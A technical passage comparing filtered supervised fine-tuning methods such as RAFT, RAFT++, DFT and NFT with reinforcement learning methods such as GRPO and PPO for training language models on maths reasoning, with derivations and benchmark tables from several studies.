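RLOO beat RAFT in all three combinations, whatever the number of samples. But RAFT easily beat PPO, another reinforcement learning method, which averaged only 42.9%. RAFT gained more from the extra samples, which makes sense because picking the best of four responses is more selective than picking the better of two.

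Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards, and RAFT's reward fell further than RLOO's at the higher noise levels. In RLOO, noise is as likely to raise a response's weight as to lower it, so it averages out over many prompts. In RAFT, noise changes which response the model imitates. In earlier experiments by Dong and colleagues, noise hurt RAFT less than PPO, but their PPO sampled only one response per prompt.

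### A filter that nearly matched GRPO

The gap between the two methods almost vanished in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers, Wei Xiong and Hanze Dong, had also worked on the original RAFT paper. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of about 860,000 maths problems, ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration, they sampled four solutions from the current model for each of 1,024 problems.

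With pass/fail rewards, RAFT keeps every correct solution instead of a single best one. Xiong and colleagues also tested an improved version, RAFT++. Each batch of samples is used for several updates, so by the later updates the model differs from the policy that generated the samples. RAFT++ corrects for this with an importance weight on each token. It also uses PPO's clipping, so here a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set amount, typically 20%, since sampling.

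The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, which could easily be noise. RAFT++, which adds a correction for old samples to RAFT, improved on RAFT by more than GRPO improved on RAFT++. The correction needed clipping as well as importance weights, because RAFT with the weights alone did worse than plain RAFT.

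The training curves differed more than the final scores. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Entropy (the spread of the model's probabilities) also fell much faster with RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues think the model stopped trying different lines of reasoning and so stopped finding new solutions. Consistent with this, raising the clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved its later results.

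REINFORCE uses failures, yet it did worse than RAFT++ on both models. In this version, a correct solution had a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with no baseline. If all four solutions to a problem are wrong, the update lowers the probability of all four without indicating what to do instead. When Xiong and colleagues removed these problems from each batch, the Llama model's reward improved substantially. Removing problems with only correct solutions had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They conclude that much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring problems with only wrong solutions.

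A filter ignores these problems too, so ignoring them is not an advantage over a filter. This helps to explain why RAFT did so well. But in the same experiment, the version of REINFORCE that subtracted each problem's average reward showed no improvement, even though this subtraction also gives a weight of zero to problems with only wrong solutions. Something else must contribute to GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE.

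### Is GRPO a filter in disguise?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples, repeated with the current model. They simplify GRPO's objective in four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty, which tends to have little effect.
2. Assume that no token reaches the clipping limit.
3. Note that all tokens in an output share the same advantage, so it can move outside the sum over tokens.
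4. With pass/fail rewards, each group has only two different advantages, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones.

If $p$ is the share of correct outputs in the group, and we ignore a factor for length, the first update is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\sum_{\text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\sum_{\text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

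The first sum is the gradient of filtered fine-tuning, with more weight on harder problems. The second sum lowers the probability of failures, which filtering does not do.

The version of "filtered" training that matched GRPO in their experiments included both sums, with equal weights for right and wrong outputs, and sampled from the current model. By the definitions used here, that is a policy gradient. The derivation does show how simple GRPO is, since GRPO doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward. Whether to call it supervised learning is mostly a question of terminology. The runs that trained only on successes are more informative for comparing GRPO with filtering.

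Samineni and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All the methods sampled from the current model.

| Task and model | Start | GRPO | Successes only | Successes and failures | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
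| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5 billion | 22.7 | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 billion | 35.8 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 63.1 | – |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 billion | 75.1 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 | – |
| Countdown, Qwen 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5 billion | 0.1 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Countdown, Llama 3 billion | 0.0 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 | – |

On GSM8K, training on successes alone trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points with every model, and adding failures closed most of the gap. Results on Countdown were erratic. Training on successes alone beat GRPO by 6 points with the smallest Qwen model but trailed it by 18 points with the larger one.

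Training on failures can make wrong answers longer. GRPO's original loss spreads an output's advantage evenly over its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token one. In the larger Qwen model's Countdown run, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under the version trained on both successes and failures, but stayed about the same length when the model trained only on successes. Samineni and colleagues warn against reading the longer outputs as a sign of better reasoning.

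### A pre-registered comparison with 100 problems

In the experiments by Xiong and Samineni, filtered fine-tuning kept drawing new samples from the current model. A simpler method samples once from the base model, keeps the correct outputs and trains on them for several passes. Chaudhry (2026) compared this method with GRPO in *Is It RL or Data?* and recorded the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training run.

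The task was a synthetic counting puzzle. One problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median (652). The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained through small matrices added to it. Before training, it attempted each problem eight times. Problems it solved at least six times counted as easy, two to five times as medium, and once or never as hard.

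The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 problems in the mixed set that the model had solved at least once but not every time. This curated set contains the problems GRPO could learn from. If GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring uninformative problems, fine-tuning on filtered successes should catch up when it uses the same 73 problems. Chaudhry predicted that it would close most of the gap.

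Both methods used the same problems and verifier. Each sampled 19,200 solutions on the easy and mixed sets, but on the curated set GRPO sampled 19,200 and the filter 14,016. The filter was tuned by searching over 27 training configurations, with no such search for GRPO, so poor tuning of the filter is unlikely to explain a GRPO win. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three seeds.

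| Training problems | Filter, one round | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The base model scored 67.3%, so a single round of filtering hardly changed its accuracy. GRPO won by 8.4 to 10.9 points. Of the three comparisons, Chaudhry pre-registered only the curated one and added the other two after seeing the test results.

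The prediction about curation failed, since the filter did 2.7 points worse on the curated set than on the mixed one. This may be because curation removed 20 of the 34 hard problems and only seven easy ones. With 192 samples per problem, some of the removed problems would have produced a few correct solutions, which may have been valuable examples.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Filtering left very little hard material to train on. Of the 7,961 correct solutions kept from the mixed set, only 595 (7.5%) were for hard problems, although hard problems made up a third of the set. Chaudhry didn't limit the number of correct solutions kept per problem. A cap of ten, as Singh and colleagues used in ReST-EM, could have raised the hard problems' share to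 about 30%.

Chaudhry then ran three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the curated problems, with new samples from the latest model in the second and third. This raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1% and closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. Some of the improvement may have come from training on more solutions for more steps, rather than from fresher samples. The 3.2-point gain is also uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

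The main gap is much larger than that, and the limit on answer length doesn't explain it. Any answer that reached 4,352 tokens scored zero, and GRPO's models wrote longer answers. Even if we count all the filter's cut-off answers as correct and all of GRPO's as wrong, GRPO leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, so many of GRPO's answers ran too long that Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

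Two control runs trained GRPO with rewards that ignored whether answers were correct. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with a reward for stating an answer in the right format. So GRPO's gain depended on rewarding correct answers. The experiment covers only one synthetic task, one small model and three seeds, and it tests a filter without a cap. GRPO beat this recipe with very few problems, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general.

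### What failures contribute

With exact averages, training only on successes and training only on failures would change the model in the same way. A real update uses only a handful of samples, so the two behave differently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the updates for a single token. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities $\pi$. If the sampled token $y$ belongs to a correct output, its logit changes in proportion to $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$, and the logit of every other token $v$ changes in proportion to $-\pi_v\pi_y$. If the output is wrong, all the signs reverse.

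Suppose the next token can be 7, 2 or 6, where 7 and 2 both lead to correct solutions and 6 leads to a wrong one.

| Token | Probability | Change after sampling 7 (correct) | Change after sampling 6 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

Training on the success pushes down the other good token more than the bad one. Training on the failure raises both good tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities.

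Repeated filtering can also eliminate good solutions by chance, even on problems that the model always solves. GRPO doesn't train on such problems, because all the rewards in the group are equal.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on the 7,500 competition problems in MATH. One run trained only on correct solutions, using almost the same loss as RAFT++, and another trained only on wrong ones. Both runs kept sampling solutions from the current model. The table shows pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, on the MATH test set.

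| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Failures, plus successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Training on successes gains 10.9 points with a single attempt, close to GRPO, but does worse than no training with four or more. After 256 attempts, it leaves 8.8% of problems unsolved, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. The model's entropy fell quickly when it trained on successes, but stayed close to its original level when it trained only on failures. GRPO was in between on both entropy and unsolved problems, so ordinary reinforcement learning also loses some variety.

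How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot one question cares about pass@1, while a programmer who can run 100 candidate programs through a test suite cares about pass@100. It also matters for training, because a filter can only keep solutions that the model still produces.

Chaudhry's experiment showed a milder version of the pattern. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems, the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, and the models fine-tuned on filtered successes 94.0% to 96.7%. These differences are within the uncertainty for so few problems. No method expanded the range of problems that the model could solve, though GRPO made it solve them more reliably.

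Training only on failures also has limits. Zhu and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably after hundreds of updates, but not when they added successes at a tenth of the weight. In Samineni's Countdown runs, training on failures alone produced a score of zero. Making wrong answers less likely helps only if the model can already produce good ones, and the Qwen maths models can produce many. A model may be able to do so even if its starting score is low. The smallest Qwen model in Samineni's experiment started at 0.1% on GSM8K and reached 55.3% from failures alone, probably because it could already do much of the arithmetic but didn't present its answers in the expected form.

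Mu and colleagues isolated the effect of failures more cleanly. They calculated GRPO's advantages as usual and then removed either the correct or the wrong solutions before each update, so the sampling and scoring within each group stayed the same. They used two models that DeepSeek had already trained to write long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and the average on four tests unlike the training data.

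| Training | AIME, 1.5 billion | Other tests, 1.5 billion | AIME, 7 billion | Other tests, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Successes only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| Failures only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Both | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |

Training on successes alone gave the lowest score of the three training methods in every column, and on AIME it made the larger model worse than before training. But the models trained this way fit the conditions of training better, losing the least accuracy when Mu and colleagues limited answers to the length used in training.

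Very small models can do badly when they don't learn from failed responses. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained on 1,800 GSM8K problems. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters started at 41.5% and ended at 50.9% with GRPO, 35.6% with GRPO without negative advantages, and 14.1% with RAFT. With 1.5 billion parameters, the same three methods gave 71.0%, 70.6% and 67.0%. RAFT may have done so badly on the smaller model partly because it kept the best of eight responses for every problem, so when all eight were wrong, the model trained on a wrong answer.

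GRPO does not always beat RAFT with small models either. In *R³L* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 47.4% with GRPO and 43.4% with RAFT on GSM8K. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it scored 72.0% with GRPO and 82.6% with RAFT.

Failures are especially useful when a check can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. A program that fails a unit test is broken, but one that passes may still have bugs the test doesn't cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains only on proven failures and treats everything that passes as unlabelled. A filter would instead train on the outputs that pass, whose labels are in doubt. With such partial checks, the negative-only method had higher pass@k than the alternatives on code, logic and maths.

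### Why the studies disagree

The results look less contradictory when we arrange the filtered methods by how often they resample and how many problems they use. The last column shows GRPO's lead in single-attempt accuracy.

| Filtered method | Training problems | Fresh samples | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT++, Xiong and colleagues | about 860,000 | throughout | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Successes only on MATH, Zhu and colleagues | 7,500 | throughout | 2.2 |
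| Successes only on GSM8K, Samineni and colleagues | 7,500 | throughout | 2.6 to 4.7 |
| Three rounds, Chaudhry | 73 | twice | 7.7 |
| One round, Chaudhry | 73 to 100 | never | 8.4 to 10.9 |

The pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differ in model, task and tuning, and Samineni's Countdown results don't fit it. None of the filtered fine-tuning runs used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so the gaps could be different for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

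Resampling has the best support, because two experiments varied it while keeping the filter the same. Fresh samples gave a clear advantage late in training in *DeepSeekMath* and a gain of about 3 points over three rounds in Chaudhry's experiment. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times in the latter experiment. These gains fit the theory, in which the filtered loss tracks expected reward less closely as the model moves away from the model that generated the samples.

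The number of problems probably matters because it determines how often the model sees the same material. Chaudhry's filtered data had an average of about 80 correct solutions to each mixed problem, and the model trained on them four times. It could lower its loss by memorising these solutions without getting better at new problems. Xiong's filter drew on 860,000 problems and rarely repeated one, so the model kept training on new problems even if its answers to each one became less varied. However, no one has yet varied only the number of problems.

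The weighting of problems could explain why Chaudhry's gap was concentrated on hard ones. A filter that keeps every success gives an easy problem, which the model solves 90% of the time, 18 times as much weight as a hard one that it solves 5% of the time. In a large group, GRPO's total weight on successes is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the easy problem gets only 1.4 times as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, problems with few correct answers would count for less. But Xiong's filter also kept every success and almost matched GRPO, and dividing by the standard deviation hardly helped there. Unequal weights may do less damage when the training set contains thousands of hard problems, each with an occasional success, than when it contains 34.

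Fine-tuning on filtered successes from Chaudhry's 100 problems would separate these explanations if it resampled at every step and kept an equal number of successes from each problem. If it still lost to GRPO by several points, the remaining gap would have to come mainly from GRPO's use of failures. Chaudhry reports that neither change was tested because the computing budget had run out.

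## Can the supervised loss be changed to follow the reward more closely?

Fine-tuning on filtered successes has two problems. The loss tracks the expected reward only through a lower bound, which loosens as the model moves away from the distribution the data came from, and the model learns nothing from failures. These problems are connected. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples encourages a model to stay close to the sampling distribution, which limits how much it can improve before it needs fresh samples. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change the loss to reduce one of these problems while keeping its supervised form.

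Many of the experiments with these methods, however, use outside demonstrations, which are solutions written by people or by a stronger model, instead of the model's own outputs. The model may give such a solution almost no probability, and the probability that its source gave it is usually unknown. A model can also improve just by copying a better source, as at eBay. Good results on demonstrations therefore don't necessarily carry over to the conversion.

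| Method | Change to the loss | Gap | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | weights each output by how much more likely it has become | loosening bound | demonstrations, own outputs in one later test |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | weights each token by the model's probability for it | loosening bound | both |
| Anchored fine-tuning | adds a KL penalty to Dynamic Fine-Tuning | drift that loosens the bound | demonstrations |
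| Proximal fine-tuning | stops raising a token once it has risen by a set amount | drift that loosens the bound | demonstrations |
| Negative-aware Fine-Tuning | adds a supervised loss for failures | unused failures | own outputs |
| Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning | weights each demonstration by the model's failure rate on the prompt | unused failures (only their number counts) | demonstrations |

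### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

The plain bound replaces the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$ with one plus its logarithm, which is accurate only while the ratio is near 1. Qin and Springenberg insert a third distribution $q$ between the model and its sampler:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\Big[\frac{q}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}\,r\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\Big[\frac{q}{\pi_0}\,r\,\log \pi_\theta\Big] + \text{constant}$$

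The constant depends on $q$ but not on $\theta$, so the loss is still cross-entropy on the kept outputs, with each output's term multiplied by $q/\pi_0$. The approximation now applies to $\pi_\theta/q$, which stays close to 1 if $q$ is a recent copy of the model. If $q$ is up to date, the weighted bound counts a success that has become twice as likely by the full factor of 2, not 1.69, and the gradient is the same as that of inverse propensity scoring.

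Qin and Springenberg illustrate the difference with two slot machines, one that pays half the time and one that always pays. The sampler picks each equally often, so two-thirds of the successes come from the better machine. A model fitted to these successes without weights picks the better machine two-thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. With the weighted loss, the better machine's successes get more weight as the model comes to prefer that machine. The odds in its favour rise from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, just as they would if the model sampled and filtered again each time, and the model ends up always choosing it.

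They describe this as recovering information from discarded failures, but the loss includes no failed attempts. It can be used to identify the machine that pays more often only because it accounts for how often the sampler chose each one. The example also depends on random rewards. A maths verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, so all kept outputs are equally good, and a model that fitted them exactly would already always pass.

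The weight for a whole output is a product over its tokens, which makes it unstable. For a 1,000-token solution, the weight is about 21,000 if every token becomes 1% more likely and 0.00004 if every token becomes 1% less likely. A few outputs would dominate each update, so Qin and Springenberg limit each token's ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8 and also clip the total weight. The inequality holds for any positive $q$, so the bound is still valid after clipping, though looser.

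Qin and Springenberg's language-model experiment used 1,000 reasoning examples from a stronger model to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Compared with plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is three problems. On 500 problems from MATH, accuracy hardly changed (94.4% and 94.8%). The stronger model's probabilities weren't available, so they used the starting model's instead. The weight therefore measured how far the model had moved since the start of training and did not correct for the text having come from the stronger model.

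In simulated-robot tests, they could estimate the sampler from the whole log. Weighting added between 0.1 and 9.6 points on three tasks with logs of mixed quality, but at most 1.6 points with logs from expert policies.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, change one line of the training code. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. Writing $\pi_j$ for $\pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$, the loss is

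$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_j \mathrm{sg}(\pi_j)\,\log \pi_j$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the factor as a fixed number. This matters, because without it the loss would be $-\pi_j \log \pi_j$, which is also zero at $\pi_j = 0$, and training would push down any token with a probability below 0.37.

The gradient of $\log \pi_j$ is $\nabla_\theta \pi_j/\pi_j$, so the factor cancels:

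$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_j \pi_j\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_j}{\pi_j} = -\sum_j \nabla_\theta \pi_j$$

DFT raises the sum of the token probabilities, while cross-entropy training raises the sum of their logarithms. Deterministic propensity matching (DPM), the 2017 method for translation logs, raises $r\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each logged output. If every reward is 1 and each token counts as a separate action, that becomes $\sum_j \pi_j$, so DFT is DPM applied token by token. DPM also sets the logging policy's propensity to 1, just as Wu and colleagues treat the expert in DFT as certain to write the demonstration in the dataset. Pang and He's GOLD had already used the same token weights as DFT in 2020.

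Weighting each token separately works much better than applying one weight to the whole output. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on demonstrations with three versions of the weight. Weighting by the probability of the whole solution, as DPM originally did, gave an average accuracy of 15.8%, no better than the starting model's 15.9%. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which the eBay researchers had used to make DPM work, gave 17.2%. Separate weights for each token gave 31.6%.

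### When does the model's own confidence help?

Cross-entropy pushes up the score (logit) of a target token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$. DFT's push is $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the target token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT and cross-entropy give likely tokens almost the same weight, but DFT gives almost none to unlikely ones. Lin and Ie's parameter $q$ controls the same kind of weighting across prompts. Applied to tokens instead, $q = 0$ gives DFT and $q = 1$ gives cross-entropy. Under their simplified growth law, a token's probability takes 98 units of time to rise from 1% to 50% with DFT, and 3.9 with cross-entropy.

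Ignoring unlikely tokens is useful when they reflect the writer's habits more than the content. After DFT training, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A model that already knows some maths has little to gain from copying another writer's phrasing. But an unlikely token is worth learning when it is a name or date the model doesn't know. Wu and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

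For maths they used 100,000 demonstrations and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Model | Start | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen maths, 1.5 billion | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen maths, 7 billion | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT's advantage over cross-entropy was largest for the three models specialised in maths, which fits the idea that DFT works best where a model is already competent. The advantage also shrank, from 13.6 points to 9.0, when the smaller Qwen model learned from demonstrations by DeepSeek-R1 instead. With that reasoning data, cross-entropy reached 29.2% and DFT 38.2%.

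Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on a model's own outputs. The same small Qwen model wrote four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, and a verifier kept about 140,000 correct ones. The first three trained methods in the table used these correct solutions. DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and GRPO sampled new solutions throughout training.

| Training | Average accuracy |
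|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| Plain filter | 24.0% |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 31.9% |
| DFT | 35.4% |
| DPO | 23.2% |
| GRPO | 32.0% |

This result is the most relevant to the conversion because only the loss changed. DFT added 11.5 points to the plain filter, and importance weights added 7.9. The plain filter was 8 points behind GRPO even with a large number of problems, which suggests that they don't make up for a lack of fresh samples.

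It's less clear why DFT helped so much here. Wu and colleagues derived the weight to cancel a factor of $1/\pi_\theta$ in the gradient on demonstrations, but that factor has already cancelled when a model starts training on its own samples. The model's likely outputs already appear more often in the data, and DFT gives them extra weight. Suppose two next words are equally correct and the model chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Cross-entropy on the model's own samples leaves these probabilities unchanged, whereas DFT keeps raising the first word's probability until it has nearly all of it.

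Some of the gain may therefore come from the model concentrating its probabilities on fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues sampled the test answers at a temperature of 1.0, where an unlucky token can ruin a long solution, so this concentration would raise accuracy even if the model learned no new maths. Testing the plain filter's model at a lower temperature would show how much of the gap this explains. If it explains most of the gap, DFT could also be a poor choice for someone who draws a hundred solutions and needs variety.

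### Limiting drift

DFT reinforces itself, because it gives a token more weight as that token becomes more likely. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu and colleagues show that DFT fits the importance-weighted scheme with a particular choice of $q$. They also prove that DFT has a tighter bound than plain fine-tuning whenever the model assigns some demonstrations a higher probability than others. But they compare the bounds without their constants, so we can learn little from the proof about how closely either method follows the reward. They make a stronger practical point, that the model can drift far from where it started as training concentrates on fewer and fewer examples.

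Their remedy adds a penalty to DFT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The KL divergence has the same direction as in SuperHF. Most runs used $\lambda = 0.05$.

The difference was largest for medical knowledge. After training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 exam questions, Zhu and colleagues averaged its accuracy over three multiple-choice tests:

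| Training | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 33.4% | 35.7% |
| Cross-entropy with the KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DFT with the KL penalty | 42.0% | 40.0% |

With 10,000 questions, neither DFT nor the penalty helped on its own, but together they added 10.6 points. With 100,000 questions, DFT worked even without the penalty, so it doesn't always fail on factual material. For maths, the anchored version scored about four points higher than DFT with 100,000 demonstrations and matched it with 30,000. On programming tasks, DFT left the Llama model slightly worse than before training, while the anchored version did about as well as cross-entropy.

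The penalty requires keeping a second model in memory, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, but training took only 24% longer than plain fine-tuning. In the same medical test, importance-weighted fine-tuning took 16 times as long as plain fine-tuning and scored about the same, 33%. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that learns from the model's own answers, scored 42.3% but took over 30 times as long as the anchored method.

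*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits drift by borrowing PPO's clipping. It replaces the logarithm in the loss with the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the ratio exceeds 1.28, the token stops contributing until the copy is next refreshed. Just after a refresh, every ratio is 1, so the update is the same as in cross-entropy, even for unlikely tokens. But clipping limits how far a token's probability can rise between refreshes, so going from 1% to 50% takes about 16 of them.

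They trained two models on long mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on maths and on seven other benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen 7 billion, maths | Qwen, other tasks | Llama 8 billion, maths | Llama, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 59.9 | 20.1 | 52.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.0 | 57.9 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Proximal | 47.0 | 61.3 | 35.9 | 59.3 |

Clipping lowered maths scores by about a point but preserved more of the models' other abilities. Much of its lead on other tasks comes from a single benchmark, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Without that benchmark, the lead falls from 3.4 points to 0.8 for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama.

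Both ways of limiting drift gave better starting points for reinforcement learning. After training with DAPO, the proximal Qwen model scored 53.3 in maths and the cross-entropy one scored 52.4. In the medical tests, DAPO reached 44.1% when it started from the anchored model, compared with 40.2% from the plain one. Neither team tested its method on a model's own filtered outputs, where drift may be less of a problem because the model trains on text it already writes.

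### A supervised loss for failures

Weights and penalties leave the second gap open, since none of these losses contains a failed output. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, close it without giving up maximum likelihood. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) works on the model's own fresh samples and starts from a simple identity. If a model passes with probability $p$ on some prompt, its outputs are a mixture of successes and failures:

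$$\pi_{\mathrm{old}} = p\,\pi^+ + (1-p)\,\pi^-$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the model restricted to its successes, the target of an ordinary filter, and $\pi^-$ is the model restricted to its failures. The sampler $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ doesn't change during an update, and the samples give an estimate of $p$. So any guess about $\pi^+$ implies a guess about $\pi^-$. NFT uses the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, as its guess about $\pi^+$, which implies

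$$\pi^-_\theta = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}} - p\,\pi_\theta}{1-p}$$

It then trains $\pi_\theta$ on the successes and $\pi^-_\theta$ on the failures, both by cross-entropy. It uses no second network, because $\pi^-_\theta$ is a formula that contains $\pi_\theta$.

In the example with four outputs, A and C fail, B and D pass, and $p$ is 0.35. A has a probability of 0.50 and makes up 77% of the failures. Before training, the formula gives A a probability of (0.50 − 0.35 × 0.50)/0.65 = 0.50. Training with cross-entropy on the failures raises this towards 0.77, which it can reach only if $\pi_\theta(\mathrm{A})$ falls to zero. With unlimited data, training on failures alone would lead to the same policy as a perfect filter.

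The gradient of this loss is close to that of reinforcement learning. At the first update, each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of $-p/(1-p)$. If two of eight solutions are correct, these weights are 1 and −0.33. Chen and colleagues also multiply each prompt's loss by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, here 1.73, to emphasise hard problems. The weights become 1.73 and −0.58, which are GRPO's advantages for such a group. They prove that the gradient always equals GRPO's when the samples come from the current model, so "supervised" describes how they derived the update more than what it does.

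The methods differ once the model has changed from the version that produced the samples. GRPO drops a token when its probability has changed too much in the intended direction, whereas NFT reduces the token's influence gradually. If a failed output becomes more likely, NFT's formula for $\pi^-_\theta$ can fall to zero or below, and the penalty grows without limit as the formula approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore cap the penalty at its initial strength, and they found that looser caps gave worse results. They also apply the formula to each token separately, to avoid unstable products over long solutions, so the exact argument about whole outputs holds only approximately.

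Each method was used to train two Qwen models on the same 17,000 maths problems. All the methods in the table sampled from the current model throughout training. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen maths, 7 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Plain filter | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

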